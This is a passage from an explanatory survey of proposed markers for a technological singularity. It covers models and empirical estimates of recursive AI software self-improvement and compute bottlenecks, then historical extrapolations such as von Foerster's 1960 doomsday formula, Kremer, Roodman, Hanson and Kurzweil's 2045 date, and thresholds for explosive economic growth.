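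L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find, which slows growth if the number of researchers is fixed. If β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve only 71% of their previous percentage growth each time the technology doubles.

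AI changes this because better technology also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of its software. The amount of labour is then L = CA, where C is computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation, as Ord does, gives:

A' = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the form A' = kA^r with

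r = 1 + λ − β.

Labour that grows with technology adds λ to the exponent, while the growing difficulty of ideas subtracts β. (Michael Kremer's model of long-run population growth has a similar feedback, with people in place of AI.)

The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the ratio form in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Much of the literature also calls this ratio r, so it is easy to confuse with the exponent. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 but the ratio is 1.2. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, but a published ratio of 1.2 does not belong in the last column of the table above.

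The *returns ratio* λ/β is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Forethought illustrates it with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into 8 months. The returns ratio is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out a runaway process.

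Self-improvement that fizzles can also be fast at first. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

An important gap in the derivation is that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. It describes a growing number of AI researchers who never become cleverer, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for the result. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. If research benefits much more from cleverer AI than from more AI, the true returns are higher than the model implies. But intelligence may also improve more slowly than efficiency, which would make the returns lower.

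### Faster than exponential, with no final date

Nothing guarantees that progress depends on a fixed power of A. Ord therefore replaces kA^r with a general function f(A) and works out how long capability would take to become infinite. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. Adding up all the gains from the starting level A₀ gives the total:

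t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, capability becomes infinite at time t*; otherwise, capability remains finite at every date, however fast it grows.

For powers of A, the integral is finite whenever r is above 1, so super-exponential growth and a finite-time singularity always occur together. This is not true of every function. If A' = kA log A, the growth rate, k log A, rises without limit, but the integral is infinite. Suppose A starts at 10 and k is set so that log A doubles every year. A is then 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,025 digits, but it remains finite then and at every later time.

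This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred this equation for a similar reason and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But even a little duplicated effort would reduce growth to a slower kind.

### How long each round takes

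These equations treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next, but even one round of the software loop takes months. When Ord includes this delay, the usual result becomes super-exponential growth without a singularity.

He counts the rounds of improvement and gives each its own generation time. His theorem says that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

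- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- capability has no upper limit as the rounds go on.

If only finitely many rounds of self-improvement happen before some date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, then capability on that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds happen before the date and capability has no upper limit, it passes every level before then.

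The size of each improvement has little effect on whether a singularity occurs. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total time is about 101 years. Capability then becomes infinite by the end of that time even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to it, because those gains also add up to infinity.

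Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the research that makes this possible. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't grow exponentially from one generation of machines to the next. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the times add up to about 3.3 years, but if it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

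The singularity disappears if generation times have a minimum, however short. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without the minimum, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. They keep doubling every month, so their speed grows about 4,000-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, although people living through it would find it hard to tell the difference.

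Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, where the same distinction applies. When each fission triggers on average more than one other, the reaction grows exponentially, because the time between generations of fissions does not shrink towards zero.

A minimum generation time for AI seems very likely. Ord's examples of improvement loops range from decades, for replacing the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips, to seconds, for rewriting the software around a model. However, he expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one quicker, and that checking each new system may require more resources. Ho and Whitfill similarly criticize the Jones model for setting no limit on how much research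 can happen in parallel. With enough AI researchers, the model predicts almost infinite progress almost immediately, even though experiments would still take time.

In the course Ord finds plausible, growth is exponential while people do the research. It becomes super-exponential as AI shortens each round of improvement, then exponential again, at a much higher rate, when the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. On this view, a finite-time singularity is a poor marker, because it would never occur even if AI transformed the world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical marker, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

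### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the returns ratio by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In the most recent estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year. This gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

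He compares this with earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one for computer vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Kind of software | Estimate by | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the efficiency of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
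| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds | Forethought | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. The input data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill got their 1.89 by measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their figures for OpenAI's staff and computing power imply a ratio slightly below 1. Neither measure captures ideas from elsewhere, such as the computer vision technique used in the design of today's language models, or the academic work that companies build on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would raise the ratio.

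Tadepalli also argues that one ratio is not enough, because the Jones model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the world's best AI researcher, which he finds implausible. He separates efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. Both ratios must be above 1 for progress to run away.

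Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. In his model, AI research never becomes fully automated, but progress can run away if the human share shrinks fast enough.

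He then drew values for all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving also mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

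Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether the self-improvement loop is already self-sustaining. On past trends, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to increase research effort by roughly 15%.

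The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised their productivity by only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop is probably getting stronger.

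This conclusion is fragile, because 9% is an average and the later points probably helped more. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. With Kwa's lower estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, each would have added 12%, which is below the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they cite one estimate of a tenfold rise. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% average.

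### Do more researchers need more chips?

The main objection to all these estimates is that AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if the number of chips stays fixed, a growing population of them has to share the same amount. Past researchers did not face this limit because their companies kept buying chips.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is below 1, AI progress can run away only if ideas get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

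Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on what they counted. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and researchers can replace each other, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

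The data can't show which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. That implies a very different ratio, although the definitions may not match.

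Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. If only the labour part grows, the returns ratio falls to a third. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their central estimates fall below 1. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, dropping from 3.21 to 1.07.

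Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. They can also choose experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first. The TasteVal result, in which Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert, suggests that AI can save computing power in this way, at least on small tasks.

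The reply works only if small experiments are informative about large models. If an idea must be tested at close to full scale, better software doesn't increase the number of possible tests, because developers also use it to make the full-scale model more powerful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that methods for the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some advances may therefore not show up in small experiments. Another possible explanation is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different methods and find them.

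Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing how much each team discovers. The result would still apply only to a world with a fixed number of chips. In the model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, AI also helps pay for more chips.

### Bounds and physical limits

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions that would prove or exclude a singularity without a full model of AI research. They write I for capability and p for the exponent. If capability always rises at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, then it becomes infinite no later than

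T = I₀^(1 − p)/(a(p − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting level. With a = 0.69, p = 1.2 and I₀ = 1, this gives the 7.2 years of the earlier example, now as the latest possible date. If capability never rises faster than aI^p with p at most 1 and a limited, there is no singularity.

Physical limits can guarantee the second outcome. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only a limited number per second. Memory and communication links impose further limits. If these limits cap the speed of improvement, capability can grow at most linearly once improvement reaches that speed. A regulator could impose a similar limit by restricting a data centre's power. But physical limits help with forecasting only if they are close to present levels, and the minimum energy per bit is far below what today's chips use.

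Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from a company's records as the percentage rise in the speed of improvement when capability rises by 1%. The result depends on how the benchmark scores are scaled, although they claim it does not. For example, if capability grows exponentially, p is 1, but the logarithm of the same capability grows linearly, which gives a p of 0. They do fix a standard unit, which would at least make results from different companies comparable.

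More fundamentally, the first bound requires p to stay above 1 at every later level of capability, which past data cannot establish. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An exponent above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the exponent may change as the easy gains run out or as AI takes over more of the work.

### What an observer could measure

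Generation time is the most informative quantity that companies don't regularly report. Ord proposes requiring companies to publish it separately for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and for the later stage, in which it practises tasks with checkable answers. An observer could then see whether the times are shrinking and approaching a minimum. If the last four rounds took 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 months, the time saved would be halving with each round, which would suggest a minimum of about four months.

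Research inputs are just as important, because faster progress may simply come from more staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how fast each part is growing. Nobody outside the companies knows what share goes to these AI systems, and it can change quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An easier way to gather evidence would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

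The measure of capability also has to be suitable. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Such a model might still be unable to learn new skills quickly or come up with original ideas.

Doubling times are the easiest to obtain, and they show whether growth is super-exponential on the chosen scale. But they combine the length of a round with the size of its gain, so they can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. Suppose each round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time in each round is then 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, halving every time as in Solomonoff's example. After a year, only two rounds have finished and capability is eight times its starting level, although adding up the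 series of doubling times would predict infinite capability by then.

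## Dates calculated from long-run trends

People were extrapolating shrinking doubling times long before there was any AI to measure. They fit a curve to a series that covers centuries, such as world population, and find the date at which the curve becomes infinite or changes character. This produces the most exact kind of marker, a specific year or even a day, such as 13 November 2026, the best-known of these dates.

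### Reading a date off a curve

The simplest curve with a final date is the hyperbola N = C/(T − t), where N is population, t is the year, C is a constant and T is the critical year. It is the r = 2 case of A' = kA^r. Since 1/N falls in a straight line to zero in year T, drawing a line through two population counts is enough to find the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting 1/N for this reason. Physicists routinely plot the reciprocals of quantities that grow toward infinity, but he knows of no demographers who do.

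*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which world population passed each billion. It rose from 2 to 3 billion between 1927 and 1960, so 1/N (with N in billions) fell from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 1/6 in 33 years. At that rate, the remaining 1/3 would take another 66 years, so 1/N would reach zero in 2026. Other pairs of milestones give other dates.

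| Milestones used | Year in which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 1 billion (1804) and 2 billion (1927) | 2050 |
| 2 billion (1927) and 3 billion (1960) | 2026 |
| 3 billion (1960) and 4 billion (1974) | 2016 |
| 4 billion (1974) and 5 billion (1987) | 2039 |
| 5 billion (1987) and 6 billion (1999) | 2059 |

By the last row, the critical date was receding faster than time was passing: it moved back 20 years in only 12.

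### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that most organisms compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people can communicate and work together against nature. More people might therefore mean faster growth. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

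The exponent 0.99 is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, with r about 2.01. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by 7%.

The formula's figure for 1960 starts from the 66.87 years between 1960 and 2026.87. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion. The table compares the formula with the actual population and with plain exponential growth from 3 billion at 1.8% a year, about the rate of the late 1950s. All figures are in billions.

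| Year | Formula | Steady 1.8% growth | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

The world had about 8.3 billion people a month before the critical date, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula gives that number for about 2005.

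Von Foerster chose the exact day, 13 November 2026, as a joke. The constant 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but it had an error margin of 5.5 years either way. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked for a suitable date near the middle of that range and found a Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday.

The formula failed because population growth slowed. It requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.7% in 1970, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate was above the formula's in 1970, when it peaked at 2.1%. The population stayed above the formula's curve for another two decades. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. He was right about the number of people, but the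 growth rate had been falling for 17 years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's accuracy began to falter only in about 1993. The growth rate is therefore the better measure to track when a curve like this is used as a marker, because it changes long before the level does.

The forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. Demographers correctly objected early on that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but this limit does not explain the failure. The formula's doubling time fell below nine months only in mid-2025, when the forecast had already been badly wrong for decades.

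In the article that presented their "doomsday" equation, von Foerster and colleagues also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he says its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

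### Kremer's feedback and its end

Von Foerster had only a loose explanation for why growth should rise with population. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a better one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two ideas: a larger population produces more inventions, and better technology allows more people to live. Johansen and Sornette set out the model in three equations, where L is population, A is technology and Y is output:

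- Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α). More people and better technology raise output, but with diminishing returns, which α (between 0 and 1) measures.
- Y/L = ȳ. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any gain leads to more people.
- A' = BLA. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and the idea improves all existing technology by a certain percentage.

The first two equations tie the size of the population to technology. If α is 1/2, for example, twice the technology supports twice as many people. Combining them with the third gives

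L' = B((1 − α)/α)L²,

so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. With von Foerster's constants, a world of 1 billion people grows by about 0.6% a year and a world of 2 billion by about 1.1%.

Kremer found this pattern in population estimates going back to one million BC. He also compared societies that had been isolated from one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is more persuasive than a good fit to one curve because it tests the proposed cause. Many mechanisms could produce a hyperbola, but few would also make technology advance more slowly in Tasmania than in Eurasia.

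The second equation stopped holding with the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) describes an economy that passes through three phases. At first, higher income leads to population growth, which keeps people near subsistence. Then technology advances faster than population growth can absorb the gains, and income per person begins to rise. Finally, parents have fewer children and invest more in educating each one, so rising income no longer produces more people. Kremer's first and third equations can still hold in this last phase, but if L stays constant, the third describes ordinary exponential growth at the rate BL. The returns exponent drops from 2 to 1, and there is no longer a critical date. The formula implies that a population of 8 billion would grow by about 4.5% a year, but the world's population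 grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1999 and 2023.

An essay by Scott Alexander, which SSC Podcast (2019) released in audio, describes this as the cancellation of the singularity. The singularity could return if something other than population growth turned higher output into faster technological progress. Machines that do research could do this, since an economy can use its output to build more of them. Ordinary investment could too. In a more general model that Johansen and Sornette examine, the pace of research increases with existing technology raised to the power θ and capital raised to the power β. Even if the population never grows, technology in the model becomes infinite at a finite date whenever θ + β is above 1. Values of 0.6 for each would therefore be enough together, but not separately.

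### One accelerating curve or several steady ones

Economic output can keep accelerating after population stops accelerating, so it is the more natural series to use today. In 2020, David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. His basic equation is g = sy^B, where y is output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. This is equivalent to A' = kA^r, with B = r − 1. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, compared with 1 for a hyperbola, so the growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.5 each time output doubles.

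Roodman's model is stochastic, which means it adds random shocks to the equation. A plague or an invention pushes output off its path, and growth continues from the new level. The model produces a range of possible futures instead of one curve, so he can calculate how surprising any stretch of history was. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

Recent growth is the forecast's weak point. Without the shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(Bg), where g is the current annual growth rate. With B = 0.55, output could reach infinity within 28 years of 2019 only if the world economy were already growing by about 6.5% a year. It was growing by about 3%, which would put the date near 2080 even if growth began to accelerate again at once. The long-run curve had been predicting too much growth for decades, much as von Foerster's did after 1993.

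The economist Robin Hanson read similar data differently. In his account, which Sandberg summarises, the world economy has grown exponentially in three successive modes, each with its own doubling time:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Each change of mode took less time than one doubling in the old mode. A singularity in this sense is a jump to a faster mode of growth. Two have already happened, and growth never becomes infinite. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every 9 to 16 days. If each mode lasts for roughly the same number of doublings, the jump should come this century.

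Hanson's marker is easy to state as a measurement, since it is a roughly hundredfold rise in the growth rate that then persists. His three modes also fit two million years of estimates better than a hyperbola does. But two past jumps are very little evidence about the size or timing of a third. His doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is also odd, because it implies growth of 11.6% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown. The fit blends the modes together, so 6.3 years may be a doubling time that the economy seemed to be approaching when Hanson made his estimate. If one starts from the actual doubling time of about 20 years, jumps of the same size lead to a doubling every one to two months.

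### Kurzweil's law and the year 2045

Ray Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns* holds that evolution, including the evolution of technology, uses the methods from each stage to create the next, so its pace increases exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the exponential growth rate itself grows exponentially. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another replaces it.

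Knowledge W grows as W' = cN(t)W, where c is a constant and N(t) is the amount of computing power, which is assumed to grow exponentially. If computing power doubles annually, so does the growth rate of knowledge. This is *double exponential* growth, which stays finite at every date, as in the A log A case. Sandberg asks why computing power should grow at a fixed exponential rate when greater knowledge ought to speed it up. With any such feedback, the equations would have a finite-time singularity.

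Kurzweil's law therefore gives no final date, and his 2045 comes from a threshold. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he set the singularity in the year when the non-biological intelligence created annually would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The calculation has three steps:

1. A brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so 10 billion brains perform 10²⁶.
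2. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so will add 10³⁵ calculations per second.

This criterion has a unit and a threshold, but the threshold is arbitrary. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million brings the date forward by ten years. The criterion also measures only the raw speed of hardware. A world with 10³⁵ calculations per second would meet it even with poor software, and AI could transform the world with far less hardware without the criterion being met.

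Kurzweil made one economic claim that people can already check. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising double-exponentially. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this with real GDP from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but in 2008 the United States entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression. In 2024, he acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed and argued that GDP misses most of the value of free digital products.

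To determine what would count as a break from the trend, FAI also fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since the end of 2020 and calculated the range in which 99% of future quarters should fall. Quarterly growth at an annual rate of 10% would be well outside that range, but 5% would not. The double-digit growth that Musk has forecast within 12 to 18 months would therefore be strong evidence of something new, while the growth of more than 5% that an OpenAI employee has forecast for 2027 would not. Even a quarter of 10% growth could be misleading if it followed a slump, as growth in 2021 did.

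### Slowdown and crisis

In the usual reading, growth keeps accelerating up to the singularity. Two other definitions reverse this, placing the singularity where acceleration ends.

The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of life and civilisation from several sources and estimated how much each had added to the complexity of the world. He assumed that a turning point was more important the sooner the next one followed. A logistic curve fit best, with the present near its midpoint, where growth stops accelerating. On this view, people now alive are seeing the fastest change there will ever be. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. The data could not distinguish the two curves, which differ clearly only after the midpoint.

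An *inflection point* of this kind works better as a marker for the past than for the present, since nobody can confirm it until change has slowed for some time. D. J. LePoire sorted discoveries in physics by subfield and obtained a logistic curve centred on 1925, which would put the singularity in physics a century ago. World population may also have passed its inflection point. The physicist Sergei Kapitza changed the hyperbolic equation so that growth took at least about 45 years, roughly a generation, to respond. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) explains that this change removes the infinity and that the population eventually levels off. The inflection point in his model is the year 2000. Ord's minimum generation time has the same effect on the growth of AI.

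The second definition is a *crisis point*, a date by which the present form of growth must end. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to population, world output and stock prices, and concluded that all three would reach a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Like Sandberg, they take the infinity as a sign that the regime will change. They compare it with a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it. They think the fall in population growth after 1970 may be the start of this change. The new regime might be an ecological collapse, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the settlement of other planets.

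This marker fits too many outcomes. Acceleration would support the theory, but so does a slowdown that began 80 years before the critical date, and the possible outcomes have little in common. The date also depends on how the curve is fitted. A plain power law fitted to population gives 2078, but Johansen and Sornette considered dates from such simple fits unreliable. To account for fluctuations around the curve and estimate the date more precisely, they added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. The best fit then gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079. Dropping a few data points changed the result little, but a fit that used only data up to 1970 disagreed with the others. Their curve for the Dow Jones share index allows an independent check. It predicted a level of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000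 in May 2024.

A related crisis theory applies to cities, which produce more wealth and innovation per person as they get larger. This can make their growth super-exponential until resources run out. In the model Sandberg describes, a city avoids collapse only if a major innovation lifts the resource limit, and each innovation must come sooner than the last. An observer could in principle measure the intervals between innovations.

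### What decides the date

The dates differ mostly because people chose different data and different curves.

| Source | Series | Curve | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1–1958 | Hyperbola | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700–2000 | Near-hyperbola | 2030 |
| Yakovenko | Population before 1700 | The same type | 3130 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, AD 0–1998 | Power law | 2078 |
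| Johansen and Sornette | Dow Jones index, 1790–1999 | Power law | 2068 |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | Stochastic power law | 2047 |
| Kurzweil | Computing power | Exponentials with a threshold | 2045 |

The calculated date depends most on the period chosen for the fit. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the population figures of her time. But she would have needed their equation, and they derived its constants partly from later data. Yakovenko's refit suggests that someone with only the figures up to 1700 would have missed by eleven centuries. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three separate hyperbolas, which end in 500 BC, AD 1200 and 1950. Each pointed to its own singularity, and population stopped following the first two curves long before their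 singularities.

The same data can fit different dates if the exponent changes too. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as critical years for population and got a reasonable fit each time, with exponents that Yakovenko gives as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says that researchers who later fitted von Foerster's formula reported exponents from 0.7 to 1.

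Lists of milestone events are even less reliable, because people remember more about recent times. Suppose a historian lists the great events of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, so the events seem to converge on a singularity at about the present day. A similar list drawn up in 1900 would have put the singularity at about 1900. Gerald Hawkins derived a date of 2053 from just five "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thought. His formula put the next one in 2021. Since no one has defined a mindstep precisely, people could disagree about whether ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, counts as one.

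Defenders of these models can reply, as Sandberg does to growth theorists, that a curve can be useful well before it reaches infinity. He adds that theories of gravity also contain infinities, which only mark where the theories stop applying, and that one should judge a growth model by how well it fits ordinary years. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives an example of such a limit. It derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the population is small compared with a certain scale, so the approximation must fail before the date it predicts.

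This defence of the models is fair, but it gives up the date, which is the part that serves as a marker. The models' fit to ordinary years also needs to be compared with that of an alternative. Steady growth of 1.8% a year would have come closer to the actual population in 1974, 1987, 2000 and 2020 than von Foerster's formula did, although the formula is reputed to have worked well until the 1990s. Yakovenko has replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, which can be tested sooner. The estimate of 8.3 billion for 2026 is already above that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations.

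## Explosive growth in economic output

Economic output is easier to check than a predicted date because statisticians publish new figures every year that show how fast it is growing. Using it as a marker still requires deciding what rate of growth counts as explosive and how long that rate must last.

### Thresholds for the growth rate

The mildest kind of growth explosion is a permanent jump to a higher constant rate, say from 3% to 10% a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones define two more extreme kinds. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. They think that Kurzweil expects a Type I explosion and that Vinge had Type II in mind.

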